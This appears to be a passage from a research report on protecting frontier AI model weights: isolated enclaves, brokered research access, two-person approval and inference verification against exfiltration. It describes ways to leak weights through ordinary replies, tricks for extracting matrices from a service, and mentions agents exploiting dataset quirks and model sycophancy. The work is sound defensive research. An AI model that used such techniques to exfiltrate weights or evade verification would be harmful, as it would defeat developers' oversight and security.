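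In a 5 May update to its safety roadmap, Anthropic (2026) moved that deadline to 30 September so that the people involved could first work on hardening its existing systems. It also wrote that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, when powerful AI might arrive.

By 19 October Anthropic had built prototype environments and spent most of its effort running workloads in them to measure the loss in productivity. It had also looked into the systems that would take longest to change before the company could work without outside connections. It had not focused on the physical security controls in its original plan. Anthropic said it had begun putting controls from its inventory into production and planned to run inference systems in isolated environments in the near future.

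Anthropic hasn't published the productivity figures, so outsiders can't tell whether an enclave would slow research by 5% or by half. The tests also don't settle the doubts from May, since a prototype without the physical controls is much easier to run than a full SL5 network. But five months after expressing those doubts, Anthropic planned to move real inference into isolation, which suggests it found at least this part workable.

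A companion project checks that a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights, so nobody can swap in an altered model unnoticed. Anthropic built a prototype that works on production inference, and it now signs all its internal token traffic. The signatures have revealed one rare, harmless glitch.

There may be little time to do the same for research. Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could fully automate the work of large research teams as early as 2027. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* warns that developers on the default path probably won't reach SL5 before AI can automate AI research. Anthropic's October update mentions plans to isolate only inference, whose code changes least, and gives no date for interpretability or training.

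## Research that still needs the weights

An enclave slows research down, and raw-weight access gives up most of the protection a service provides. A developer therefore has reason to reserve both for the projects that need them. Labels such as "interpretability" or "fine-tuning" are too broad to identify those projects, so the developer has to look at what each project does to the weights.

### A test for any project

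Four questions sort most projects:

1. Does the project read the weights as data, for example to rank or compare them?
2. Does it change the architecture or the numerical format of the weights?
3. Does it update all the weights, and not just an adapter?
4. Does it need code that the inference or training service can't run?

If every answer is no, the project can use an unmodified service. The honesty experiment, which uses an adapter and a standard loss, is one such project.

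Some research requires a program to work on the weights directly, but the researcher doesn't have to control that program. For instance, full fine-tuning updates every weight, but a training service can do it and keep the updated weights. The developer can look for other ways to support the research before giving out the weights. The service's own team might add the needed operation and return only a small result, or a less sensitive model might be enough. If neither works, the researcher's code could run in an enclave as a signed job. A project has a case for raw-weight access only when none of these options works.

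### Redwood's sorting

In October 2025, Redwood Research did a rougher version of this exercise, asking which research inside frontier developers needs direct access to dangerous weights. It counted weights as dangerous if the model was more capable than any available at the time.

Most research on reinforcement-learning algorithms, new training tasks and how training affects a model's personality would fit an interface like Tinker's. Performance engineering, pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) and work on new optimisers need finer control, but researchers can usually do this work on small models or very early checkpoints of big ones. The same might be true of quantisation, which stores weights in fewer bits. Interpretability is the main field that still needs the weights of frontier models.

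Redwood Research concluded that most machine-learning work at AI companies, perhaps the vast majority, could plausibly go ahead without the weights of powerful models. It didn't count any projects, and it was unsure how this would change as the amount of research labour grows. It also pointed out that a developer gains a lot even if some researchers still need the weights. If 10% did, for example, security staff could concentrate on those few.

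Which research needs restricted weights changes as public models improve. Once anyone can download a model as capable as a developer's old one, the old weights are no longer dangerous in this sense, and researchers can use either model as a stand-in. Some interpretability research doesn't need the weights either, since a hosted model can already support most methods that work on activations.

### What published research has used

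*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) is the earliest count of researchers' access needs. Bucknall and Trager sorted access into sampling from a model, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals, modifying its internals, and having background material such as training data or sibling models of other sizes. They then coded 66 AI safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers. The papers came from five AI organisations' publications since 2020 and from later work that cited those publications.

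| Research area | Papers | Own organisation's model or open weights | API only | Several kinds of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 25 | 23 | 0 | 2 |
| Alignment | 19 | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| Evaluation | 15 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Robustness | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

None of the 25 interpretability papers relied on an API alone, while a third of the evaluation papers did. Almost three quarters of the alignment papers fine-tuned a model. Redwood ranked the fields in broadly the same order two years later.

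The counts show what access researchers had, which may be more than they needed. Someone who has the weights will use them even for an experiment that a service could run, and in 2023 interpretability researchers had hardly any hosted alternative. One interviewee said of interpretability that "you'd need everything", then added that it might one day be possible through an API. Another said that all the techniques were based on activations, which were slightly more common than other internals in the coded papers. The interviewees disagreed about whether a service could hide the model's internals. One thought that researchers could locate where a model does something without seeing any activations or weights, and another thought that any tool for this would reveal much of the architecture.

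In a larger study, *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reviewed 557 papers from 2019 to 2024 that named one of eight open-weight model families. They analyzed only the 258 that used a model in a way that required the weights. Many papers did several things, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

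| Use | Share of the 258 papers | Could a service that keeps the weights do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 67% | Usually |
| Examining internals | 27% | Usually for activations, less often for weights |
| Compression | 27% | With standard recipes |
| Other modifications | 16% | Sometimes |
| Continued pretraining | 8% | Yes, and Amazon offers it for its Nova models |
| Combining models | 8% | Yes, if it stores both models |
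| Testing hardware | 1% | No |

The last column is a judgement about what a developer could build now. Miller and colleagues compared the papers with OpenAI's fine-tuning API, which by June 2025 accepted at most 512 MB of data by default, offered three preset algorithms and let users change a handful of settings. By that standard, a paper needed the weights if it introduced a new loss. One of their examples, from the University of Virginia and Princeton, is a method that teaches a model to prefer better answers. It scores each answer by the average log probability of its tokens, so a researcher could now run it through Tinker's custom losses without access to the weights.

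A better training service wouldn't help everyone in the sample, because 84 of the 258 papers (a third) involved no fine-tuning. Some of those only read activations. That share can't be used to estimate how much research needs weights, because the researchers had already removed papers that only prompted a model. Academics co-wrote 87% of the papers, and they rarely do the pretraining or performance engineering that many people at a frontier developer work on.

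*Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI*, a LessWrong post, is the closest thing to a 2026 survey. It used a language model to rate 477 AI safety papers and posts from 2019 to 2025 by how much their central result depended on frontier models. Only 13 (2.7%) could not have reached that result without one. The share was 6.1% for work involving frontier developers and 8.9% for research on controlling and monitoring untrusted models, which is hard to test on a model too weak to subvert anything. Of 104 interpretability papers, 86.5% used no model or managed with one well behind the frontier.

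That survey measures whether research needs a capable model, which is different from needing the model's weights. It still helps show where substitutes could work, because a result that holds on an older open model doesn't require access to a secret checkpoint. The ratings are rough. The author checked ten by hand and agreed exactly with five, though none of the disagreements involved the frontier-dependent category. The post also can't cover unpublished work inside developers, where its author expects the most frontier-dependent research.

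Researchers outside AI developers also ask for interfaces. In a 2026 discussion of the post *Model access for third-parties*, one commenter distinguished between using AI to speed up work and studying the AI itself. For the second, the commenter wanted fine-tuning interfaces, access to model internals and the ability to prefill the model's answers. A service can offer all three without handing over the weights.

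### Pretraining and optimisers

A pretraining experiment changes the architecture or the training recipe and updates every weight, so the answer to most of the test's questions is yes. But the researcher needs no protected weights at the outset because training starts from random numbers. A small experiment also produces only a small model, which isn't worth stealing.

An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into new weights. A common one keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square. At every step it subtracts from the weight a small multiple of the first average divided by the square root of the second. A researcher who invents a new rule has to replace that calculation, so their code reads and writes every weight at every step. A training service that offers a fixed set of update rules can't run the new one, and the obvious substitute is to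 test it on a small model.

Researchers have long distrusted results from small models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, a study from Meta and New York University, traced much of the trouble to poor tuning. They trained models with 4 to 34 million weights and fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size p and the amount of training data d:

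L(p, d) = E + a/pˣ + b/dʸ

Here E is the loss that no amount of size or data removes, and the other letters are constants to fit. The researchers then checked the prediction on a model with 268 million weights. When they tried only 4 combinations of settings, such as learning rates, at each size, they saw no law. With 64 combinations the law appeared but predicted poorly, and with 256 its predictions were accurate. Small models are more sensitive to these settings than large ones. At 4 million weights, 7.9% of random settings came within a small margin of the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

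The tuning is feasible because small runs take little compute. If data grows in proportion to model size, one run with a billion weights takes as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million.

Lourie and colleagues then used the approach on an old question, whether a transformer should normalise its activations before or after each block of computation. The field took nearly three years to settle on "before". Their small models gave the same answer, but the researchers knew it in advance, which makes this an easier test than an open question. The extrapolation was also shaky, because it depended on whether the two designs shared one value of E. In the extrapolation, normalising afterwards eventually won at sizes beyond those they had tried if each design had its own value, but never if they shared one.

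The example model is about 450 times the size of the largest model in the study. Small models can rule out bad ideas about architecture and optimisers, but at that size difference a developer will want to test the remaining ideas at larger scales before committing to a big run. Research on training data is harder. When two models learn from the same data, equal loss usually means roughly equal abilities, so researchers can use loss as a stand-in for ability. This stops working when they change the data, so Lourie and colleagues limit their advice to models trained on the same data.

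### Performance engineering

Performance engineers make a model run faster on particular chips. Their code loads all 240 GB of the example model's weights, splits them across accelerators and schedules the multiplications. A multiplication generally takes the same time whatever the numbers are, so an engineer can measure the speed using random numbers in the same shapes as the weights. A thief who copied the files of random numbers would learn only the architecture.

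One influential example in the CSET sample is a 2022 algorithm that computes attention faster and with less memory. University researchers demonstrated it on GPT-2, and at least seven other papers in the sample used it. It saves time mainly by moving less data in and out of slow memory, so its speed does not depend on what GPT-2 has learned.

Some aspects of a model's speed depend on its learned weights. In a mixture-of-experts model, the weights determine which experts each token goes to, and a popular expert becomes a bottleneck. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them, which saves more time the more often the two agree. Random weights don't give realistic timings in either case. Redwood Research suggests using early checkpoints for performance work, and these are probably good enough for developing the code. The team that serves the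 model can then repeat the measurement on the finished weights and report the timings.

Tests on special hardware still need the weights, because the model has to run on the device itself. Miller and colleagues found only three papers of this kind. In one, researchers ran a compressed model based on Llama-3 on a MacBook Pro and a Xiaomi phone. For such tests, a developer should use a model whose weights it could accept being leaked.

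### Quantisation, pruning and merging

A simple four-bit quantisation takes the weights in groups of, say, 128, and finds a scale s for each group. It then replaces every weight w with s × q, where q is the whole number between −8 and 7 closest to w/s. This shrinks the example model from 240 GB to about 62 GB, including the scales. More careful methods choose the rounding that least disturbs the matrix's output on sample text. If X holds the activations that go into a matrix W, they look for the rounded matrix Ŵ that minimises

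‖WX − ŴX‖².

Quantization code reads every weight and writes a new checkpoint. One highly cited study in the CSET sample applied a range of quantization methods to Llama-3 and found that quality dropped significantly at very low precision.

The researcher in such a study needs only the compressed model's scores and speeds, not the file. A service could run standard recipes and keep the compressed model. A new recipe needs new code, which the researcher can write and debug on an open model. Redwood Research wasn't sure that substitutes would be enough here, because it might be important to test the model that the developer will deploy. That doubt seems justified, because rounding error depends on the particular values in a model, and a few unusually large ones can spoil a method that worked on other models. The final test should therefore run as a signed job on the real checkpoint.

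Pruning removes weights from a model. Nvidia researchers cut a Mistral model from 12 billion weights to 8 billion and a Llama model from 8 billion to 4 billion by removing whole structures, then training what was left to imitate the original. A researcher can do the first half of such a study on a hosted model, because setting a neuron's activation to zero has exactly the same effect on the output as deleting the neuron. This lets the researcher measure how much a cut would reduce quality before anyone makes it. The retraining is harder to host because it updates every weight of a new architecture, so the training service has to accept modified designs or the job has to move to an enclave.

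Merging is simpler. The usual method averages two models of the same shape, weight by weight:

W = λW₁ + (1 − λ)W₂

One team in the CSET sample tried three ways of merging a general model with one specialised in biology. With further training, the merged models came close to GPT-3.5 Turbo on medical tests. The researcher only has to choose the mixing weight λ and read the scores, so a service that stores both models can do the rest. If both are adapters on the same base, the service can leave the base unchanged, because the merged model is W + λB₁A₁ + (1 − λ)B₂A₂.

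The service should refuse to merge a protected model with a file that a researcher uploads. The researcher could upload a model made mostly of zeros and choose a different λ for each layer to remove the effect of everything except one protected matrix. That matrix would then be much easier to work out from the outputs.

### Editing weights by hand

Researchers sometimes change specific weights to see what they do, or to make a model safer. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) describes AI agents that looked for training methods to fix ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models. The agents tried to counter jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into dropping its refusals, by combining fine-tuning with edits to the model's "refusal direction", a direction in its activations associated with refusing.

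Suppose r is such a direction, with length 1. To stop a matrix from writing along r, an editor replaces W with W − r(rᵀW). This changes nearly every number in the matrix, so it looks like a job for someone with the weights. But if the original matrix turns an input x into y = Wx, the edited one produces

y − r(rᵀy).

The host can apply that change to y as the model runs, without modifying W. An edit that adds a low-rank matrix to W is equivalent to an adapter, so a training service can treat it like any other adapter. Only edits that depend on the individual values in W, such as deleting the smallest 30%, need a program that reads the weights.

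### Interpretability that reads the weights

Interpretability that works on the weights themselves is what remains of Redwood's exception, and it comes in several forms.

**Circuits from weights.** A researcher can sometimes work out what part of a model does from its weights, without running any text through it. Each neuron in a feed-forward block has a row in the first matrix, which determines what it responds to, and a column in the second, which determines what it adds to the residual stream. Multiplying the column by the model's output matrix scores every token in the vocabulary by how much the neuron promotes it. Researchers in the CSET sample reverse-engineered feed-forward layers to learn how a model builds up its predictions.

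The dot product of one neuron's column with a later neuron's row estimates how strongly the first feeds the second. Two layers of the example model have 1.6 billion such pairs of neurons. The full table takes up 3.2 GB, twice the size of the two matrices it is computed from, and could reveal a lot about their contents. A service could compute the table and return only the 1,000 strongest connections, which fit in 6 KB. For many studies, that would be enough to choose which neurons to examine on the hosted model.

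**Parameter decomposition.** Here the researcher tries to write each matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

W = Σ uᵢvᵢᵀ,

so that the model needs only a few of the pieces for any one input. Ideally each piece then does one recognisable job. The code has to read W, because the pieces must add up to it. For the same reason the result is a copy of the weights in another form. With 20,000 pieces, a 10,000 × 10,000 matrix turns into 400 million numbers, four times as many as it started with. The pieces should stay in an enclave, and the researcher can query which of them are active on a given text, as with a sparse autoencoder.

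**Comparing checkpoints.** If the researcher fine-tunes the honesty model in full and wants to know which layers changed most, the service can return the size of the difference between each matrix's old and new versions. That is one number per matrix, or 600 for the example model. The service can also return the strengths of each matrix's main directions without the directions themselves, which takes 12 MB for the whole model.

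One study in the CSET sample tracked how weights changed during training to find out which training examples had influenced a behaviour. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) argues that even full access to the weights isn't enough for such questions, which often require some combination of training data, intermediate checkpoints and gradients. A developer's service can hold all of these. It can estimate an example's influence by taking the dot product of the gradient for that example and the gradient for the behaviour, then return only that number. For the 10,000 honesty conversations, the results would total 40 KB.

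The service has to fix the form of these summaries. If researchers could choose any two vectors u and v and ask for uᵀWv, they could recover any single weight exactly by using vectors with a single 1 in each, and then loop to get the rest. So a service can support weight-based methods that people already know how to specify, but exploratory work still needs an enclave. Weight-based research probably loses the most from brokered access, because researchers often discover what they are looking for by exploring the weights.

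### Debugging a failed run

None of CSET's eight categories covers debugging, which seldom appears in papers but can be urgent for a developer. If the loss suddenly shoots up after a large training run has gone well for three weeks, an engineer typically loads the last good checkpoint, replays the batches that followed, and adds checks between layers until they find the first bad number. The replay uses all the weights and needs code that nobody wrote in advance.

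Good records reduce how often this happens. The training program can log four statistics for each of the example model's 600 matrices at every step, for example the average size of the weights and of the gradients. This adds about 10 KB a step, or 1 GB over 100,000 steps. An engineer or an AI agent can read the log without seeing the weights. Many faults, such as a broken chip or a corrupt batch of data, will show up there or in the cluster's own logs.

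Small models are poor substitutes here because a fault may depend on how the weights are spread over thousands of chips, or on a number that overflows only late in a long run. A ready-made replay job that lets the engineer choose from approved checks would cover more cases. If it doesn't find the fault, the developer must either leave the accelerators idle for a day while waiting for each new signed version of the job, or let someone work on the live checkpoint. This is the strongest case for raw-weight access. Access can be limited to two named people for a few hours, inside an environment that caps outgoing data.

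### Do results on substitutes carry over?

Much of this sorting relies on smaller or older models standing in for the protected one. *Position* (2025), which calls on frontier developers to release small "analog" versions of their models, argues that this should work because models' internal representations grow more alike as the models get bigger, and because abilities improve smoothly with size. On that view, a method that steers a concept in a model with a billion weights should also do so in one with 70 or even 700 billion. Direct tests of this prediction have had mixed results.

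The best evidence in its favour comes from Chen and colleagues. Their agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, developed methods on open models with 2 to 7 billion weights. For each of the ten kinds of misbehaviour, the researchers then applied a leading method to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times the size. The improvement held up on a test the agents had never seen. But even the largest of these models had at most about 33 billion weights, roughly a quarter as many as the example model.

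In an earlier project, by contrast, Anthropic took the best method its agents had found on small open models, tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, and found no statistically significant improvement, according to its *Automated alignment researchers*. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports a gain of 0.5 points and gives the small models' sizes as 0.5 and 4 billion weights. Anthropic suspected that the way Sonnet 4 expresses its preferences partly explained the result, and it had tried only one simple scoring method. It also acknowledged that the agents tend to exploit quirks of the models and datasets they work with.

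The later project differed in scale, and it also required agents to improve on three to five tests of each misbehaviour at once. Chen and colleagues found that methods tuned on a single test didn't generalise, so varied tests seem to be part of what makes a small model useful. Neither project shows that a method found on a 4-billion-weight model will work on a frontier model.

A smaller version of a frontier model can also be a misleading substitute for it. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) measured sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, in Google's Gemini models, where Pro is the larger version and Flash the smaller. Pro was more sycophantic than Flash in generation 2.5, with average scores of 1.94 and 1.71, but less sycophantic in generation 3.0, with scores of 1.46 and 1.53. A researcher who relied on the 2.5 results to assume that Flash understates Pro's sycophancy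 would have been wrong about generation 3.0.

Early checkpoints raise a different problem, because "early" has two meanings. Redwood meant checkpoints from before the model becomes very capable. Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 that had missed most of its alignment training. They put Opus 4.8 at 158 on a general capability index, slightly above Sonnet 5's 156. A checkpoint like that is nearly as useful to a thief as the finished model and has fewer safeguards, so it needs at least as much protection.

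The same experiment shows that some frontier research needs little access. Sonnet 5 could write training data but could not change the training method. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 datasets. The best one, with about 2,400 examples, brought the checkpoint to 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the released model. Hosted fine-tuning would have been enough for the agent's part of the work.

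Methods don't always transfer between models, so a sensible routine is to develop and debug them on open or small models, whose weights researchers can use freely, and then test the promising ones on the protected model through a training or inference service. Anthropic needed one trial on Sonnet 4 to find that a method had not transferred, and would have missed the failure without it.

### Matching projects to interfaces

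| Research | Interface that suffices | What researchers lose | When raw-weight access is justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour tests | Inference service | Very little | Never |
| Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning with adapters | Training service | Some speed; losses that depend on activations | Never |
| Full fine-tuning | Full-weight session on a training service | Shared hardware; new optimisers | Never |
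| Interpretability based on activations | Hosted model with limits on exports | Bulk raw activations | Never |
| Pretraining and optimisers | Small models trained from scratch | Confidence at large scale, above all for data research | Only for a large confirming run, and only for the people who operate it |
| Performance engineering | Random weights or an early checkpoint, then timings from the serving team | Effects that depend on the finished weights, until the last test | Rarely, when a fault appears only with the finished weights |
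| Quantisation, pruning and merging | Standard recipes on the service; open models for new methods, then a signed job | Quick changes at full scale | Rarely, when a method fails only on the final model and signed jobs can't show why |
| Interpretability that reads weights | Fixed summaries from the service; an enclave for new methods | Free exploration | When the question concerns a frontier model and nobody can specify the analysis in advance |
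| Debugging a large run | Detailed logs and a ready-made replay job | Time | When replay fails and the run is standing idle, for a few hours and with a second person present |

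## The staff and services that keep access to the weights

Under brokered access, researchers' scripts can't read the weights, but some programs and people still need access to them. A program must read the 240 GB of weights from storage before the service can answer any requests, engineers must be able to repair that program, and every training run creates new weights.

| Holder | What it could do | Main control |
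|---|---|---|
| The service's own identity, the credential it shows to weight storage | Read every checkpoint the service offers | A separate identity for each model, valid only for approved code on named machines |
| The loading process, which copies a checkpoint to the accelerators | Write a second copy somewhere else | No network route except from storage to the accelerators, and no input from researchers |
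| Engineers who deploy or debug the service | Release a version that copies the weights, or read them from a live machine's memory | A second reviewer for each release, and no standing access to live machines |
| Storage administrators | Change permissions, copy files, restore backups | Encryption, with a different team in charge of the keys |
| Cloud partners | Reach the hardware and software underneath the developer's own | Keys that the developer holds, hardware that shields memory, audits |
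| Training runs | Save checkpoints wherever their credentials allow | Permission to write to one location and read back only their own files |

The engineers are the hardest group to restrict, because their job is to change the code that handles the weights. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company requires extra reviews for some changes to repositories that contain model weights and security infrastructure. Engineers must sign their changes cryptographically, and named teams own the critical parts of the code. Debugging needs its own rules because many programs save their memory to disk when they crash, and the file from the process that loads the weights would contain them. The service should turn off these crash files, and engineers can reproduce most crashes on a copy of the model filled with random numbers.

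Encryption doesn't protect the weights from a storage administrator who can also get the key. Backups have the same weakness, so *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* recommends that developers restrict and log every restore. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* advises operators to treat checkpoint storage as a high-privilege system and to give the management network their highest level of protection. Technicians use that network to control servers remotely, so an intruder on it could tamper with the machine that runs the service.

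*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a LessWrong post, argues that a developer's weights are at most as secure as its compute providers. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company's protections cover its cloud environments without exception. Even with those protections, a provider's own administrators have privileges that no researcher has. Attestation and shielded memory limit what those administrators can do but don't rule out physical attacks. A developer can also move to its own data centres, though it must then guard the buildings itself. Anthropic added goals for physical and platform security in October 2026 because it was building more of its own data centres.

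Training runs can't sit behind an inference service, because they produce the weights that the service will later hold. A run that saves a checkpoint every three hours for 60 days writes 480 checkpoints. It needs to read only the latest files, to recover from a crash, and a separate program can delete most of the rest. When a finished model moves to the serving machines, the developer should change the encryption keys so that people who worked on training don't keep access by default.

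Moving the weights can add another person who holds them. Thiergart and colleagues keep each weight enclave inside one building and have developers use encrypted disks to carry anything too big for the outgoing data limit. At the 7.6 kB per second worked out earlier for the example model, a checkpoint would take a year to cross the network, so somebody has to carry it, and that person shouldn't have the key.

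### An exception, step by step

Suppose a large training run fails. The ready-made replay job traces the fault to one matrix in layer 63, but nobody can tell from the logs why its values overflow. An engineer asks for the weights, and the request might go like this.

1. The engineer names the checkpoint, the matrix, the checks already tried and the time needed. Someone from the service's team looks for another way, such as adding a check to the replay job. That would take a day, and meanwhile the accelerators would sit idle.
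2. The engineer signs in with a physical security key, and a second person from another team approves the request.
3. The storage system grants read access to that one checkpoint for four hours.
4. The checkpoint opens on a machine that has no route to ordinary storage and records every command. Both people stay for the session. At 7.6 kB per second, the machine could send out at most 109 MB in four hours, or 0.05% of the model.
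5. When the session ends, the system wipes the machine's memory and destroys the temporary key that encrypted its working files, which makes any leftover copy on its disk unreadable. If the engineer has repaired the checkpoint, the service stores the new version under the same protection as the old one.
6. The next day, someone who took no part compares the recording with the request, confirms the deletion, and decides whether the replay job should gain the check that was missing.

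Each step covers a gap in another. For example, the time limit stops new reads but doesn't remove a copy the engineer has already made, so the machine has to keep copies from leaving.

The approval step is the oldest part of this design. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) called for systems in which nobody has persistent access to critical environments and staff must ask a coworker for time-limited access, giving a business reason. By May 2025 Anthropic had automated this for model weights. An employee authenticates with a physical key, gives a justification and gets a second party's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. A thief who takes over one employee's account therefore still needs another person to agree.

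Software that merely asks for two approvals has its own administrator, who might be able to switch the rule off. Thiergart and colleagues suggest enforcing it with split knowledge, in which no one person has the whole key. In the simplest version, the system takes the encryption key K, generates a random string R of the same length, and gives one custodian R and the other

S = K ⊕ R,

where ⊕ flips each bit of K wherever R has a 1. Either share alone is random noise. Together they give back the key, because S ⊕ R = K, and protected hardware can combine them without showing K to either custodian.

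Two people can still collude, or the second can approve without reading. The draft standard calls for at least one of the two to have passed its deepest level of vetting, which includes interviews with the person and their references, and it cites advice to rotate the pairs. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether a private company's vetting is good enough against the most capable states, or whether governments would have to help. Carelessness is easier to address. Someone who approves 50 weight requests a day will stop paying attention, as Anthropic's staff did when approving its coding agent's commands, but someone who gets two a week is more likely to read them carefully.

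In an emergency, one person should be able to shut a service down or cut off an account, even if reading the weights always requires two people. According to the US government guidance behind the draft, dual authorisation can be risky when safety requires an immediate response.

### Fewer holders, with more at stake in each

If 500 researchers each start four jobs a day that load weights, security staff have 2,000 legitimate reads to monitor daily, and a detector with a 1% false alarm rate would raise 20 false alarms. With brokered access, almost every legitimate read comes from the service or an approved exception, so staff can treat any other read as suspicious. They can also watch the whole recording of each exception. Anthropic makes a similar argument for its two-party control, which it says reduces the area it has to monitor for attacks.

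The argument depends on exceptions staying rare. A temporary bypass that nobody closes becomes ordinary raw-weight access. In 2025 Anthropic said its next steps included reducing exceptions to and bypasses of its own controls, and tracking how quickly it resolves them. A developer should probably report internally how many exceptions it has and how quickly it resolves them, and treat a repeated exception as a sign that the service is missing a feature.

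The drawback is that a thief who takes over a service with a single identity gets every model behind it, including unreleased models and helpful-only versions. Without brokered access, a thief with a researcher's credential gets only the checkpoints that the researcher's project can read.

Brokering can still be a large improvement. If each of 500 researcher accounts had a 0.1% chance per year of leading to a theft, independently of the others, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 39%. The service would have to be almost 400 times as vulnerable as a single account to be as risky as all 500 together. These figures are invented. A determined attacker would put far more effort into the service than into any one account, but the service is easier to defend.

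Giving each model its own identity and machines limits the damage from a break-in, because someone who gets into the server for the honesty model can't read the weights of an unreleased one. It also leaves more accelerators idle, since separate groups of machines can't share capacity. A sensible compromise is to separate models by protection level and let models on the same level share machines. Adapters on one base model should share machines anyway.

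An intruder in the service could also tamper with results. If somebody replaced the fine-tuned honesty model with the original, the researcher would conclude that the training had no effect. Researchers who held the weights could check which file they had loaded, but those using a service need another way to confirm which model they are running.

### Recomputing a sample of outputs

Inference verification means checking that an output came from the stated weights and input. In principle, cryptography can prove this without repeating the work, but for models the size of Meta's Llama 2, producing a proof takes hundreds to thousands of seconds per token. Rinberg and colleagues, whose November 2025 paper has an Anthropic co-author, instead recompute a random sample. They designed the method to detect weights hidden in ordinary replies, but it also detects a swapped model, a secretly altered prompt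 and bugs.

A separate, trusted log stores each prompt and reply with the model version, code version and random seed. The verification server picks replies to check, and nobody can know which ones. It then runs the model once over the prompt and the finished reply together, which gives the model's scores at every position without generating the text again.

Many inference programs choose a token by adding a random number to each token's score and taking the highest total. For a score zᵢ, a temperature T (which controls how strongly the model favours likely tokens) and a random number gᵢ, the chosen token is

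argmaxᵢ (zᵢ/T + gᵢ).

The seed fixes all the gᵢ, so the verifier can repeat the choice. An honest server's choice will still occasionally differ from the verifier's, because accelerators round numbers differently from run to run. If the two highest totals are 5.31 and 5.30, rounding could easily reverse them, but if they are 5.31 and 3.10, rounding would not explain a mismatch. Rinberg and colleagues therefore estimate how likely each token was, given the seed and a small amount of noise. They call a token dangerous if it is too unlikely by that estimate and also ranks outside a cut-off, such as the top eight, in the model's scores.

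The researchers tested this on four open models with up to 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts and replies of up to 500 tokens. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, replies that passed the check could carry less than 0.5% as much hidden data as unchecked replies. Stealing a model would therefore take at least 200 times as long, so taking a one-terabyte model through a busy service would require more than 200 days instead of about one. The 0.5% figure is a calculated upper limit under the paper's assumptions, and the researchers expect the real leak to be much smaller.

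The false alarm rate is less clear, because the introduction puts it at 0.01% and the abstract at under 1%. Even at 0.01% per token, about one honest 500-token reply in 20 would contain a false alarm. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* reports that, on its four models, 41% to 87% of honest replies had at least one token that didn't match the replay. A rule that raised the alarm at the first dangerous token gave a false alarm in at least 98% of honest streams of 250 replies. Rinberg and colleagues left the choice of rule to whoever runs the service, so this tests only one simple way to use their scores.

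The later study's own test avoids this by adding up weak evidence from many replies. With its false alarm limit set at 1%, it raised no false alarms in 1,000 simulated honest streams for each model, and it needed a median of 6 to 14 replies to catch the attackers who ignored the seed. It missed slow leaks most often on the two mixture-of-experts models, where honest mismatches were also more common. The test needs recalibrating when the model or the serving software changes. The study used 250 honest replies to calibrate each model, which is little work for one product but a lot for a research service with hundreds of adapters.

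Recomputation takes little accelerator time. Accelerators are three to five times as efficient at reading a finished reply as at writing it. If 1% of replies are bad, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one. The verifier needs a sample of 12,460 for the same chance of including at least 100, which gives a much firmer basis for an alarm. At 500 tokens per reply, one batched copy of the example model could recheck the larger sample in about eight minutes, plus the time to read the prompts.

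The larger drawback is that the verification server needs its own 240 GB copy of the weights, and the method assumes that an attacker can't reach that server. Rinberg and colleagues suggest running it on isolated machines with simple code and perhaps a separate team, and letting out little more than its verdicts. The logs have to be just as trustworthy, since the check misses any reply that a server sends without logging it. The verifier also needs an independent record of each checkpoint's hash. Otherwise, someone could replace the file in storage and both servers would load the same wrong model.

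Verification can detect a problem, but people have to respond to it. It can't detect an administrator copying a file, and it covers only the outputs that someone knows how to recompute. Both studies tested text. For activations, Rinberg and colleagues cite a companion study by Karvonen and colleagues, which detected a model stored at four bits per weight from short fingerprints of its activations over as few as two tokens. A developer could probably check a hosted interpretability service in a similar way.

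### Anthropic's prototype and token signing

In April 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building, by 30 September, a prototype of what it then called provable inference. It worried that very sophisticated attackers might modify its models after training to sabotage its work or to make the models serve the attackers' goals.

By 19 October the prototype was running on production inference. Anthropic had also switched to the name "inference verification", because several methods can give high assurance and "provable" suggested a narrower approach than it needed. The company gave no detection rate, false alarm rate or cost, so outsiders cannot compare the prototype with the published methods.

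While building it, Anthropic began signing all its internal token traffic. Signing systems generally use a secret key to compute a short code from a message. The recipient checks that the code matches, and the check fails if anything changed the message on the way. Unlike recomputation, this doesn't require running the model again or allowing for rounding noise. The signatures have caught one benign glitch, which shows that the check works on live traffic and can detect a rare error. This is little evidence of how well the check would work against a deliberate attacker, who would try to get a valid signature.

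A research service needs both signatures and recomputation. Signatures protect tokens after they leave the inference server, but recomputation is needed to detect a compromised server, which can sign whatever it produces if it holds the signing key. That key needs the same protection as the keys to the weights, because anyone who copies it could forge results for every experiment that relies on the service.

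## What developers' security commitments say

Outsiders can't inspect a developer's storage permissions, so they must judge how it handles weights mostly from what it publishes. The main documents are frontier safety frameworks, in which a company says which abilities would make a model dangerous and how it will protect a model that has them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, lists twelve companies with such a framework, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI.

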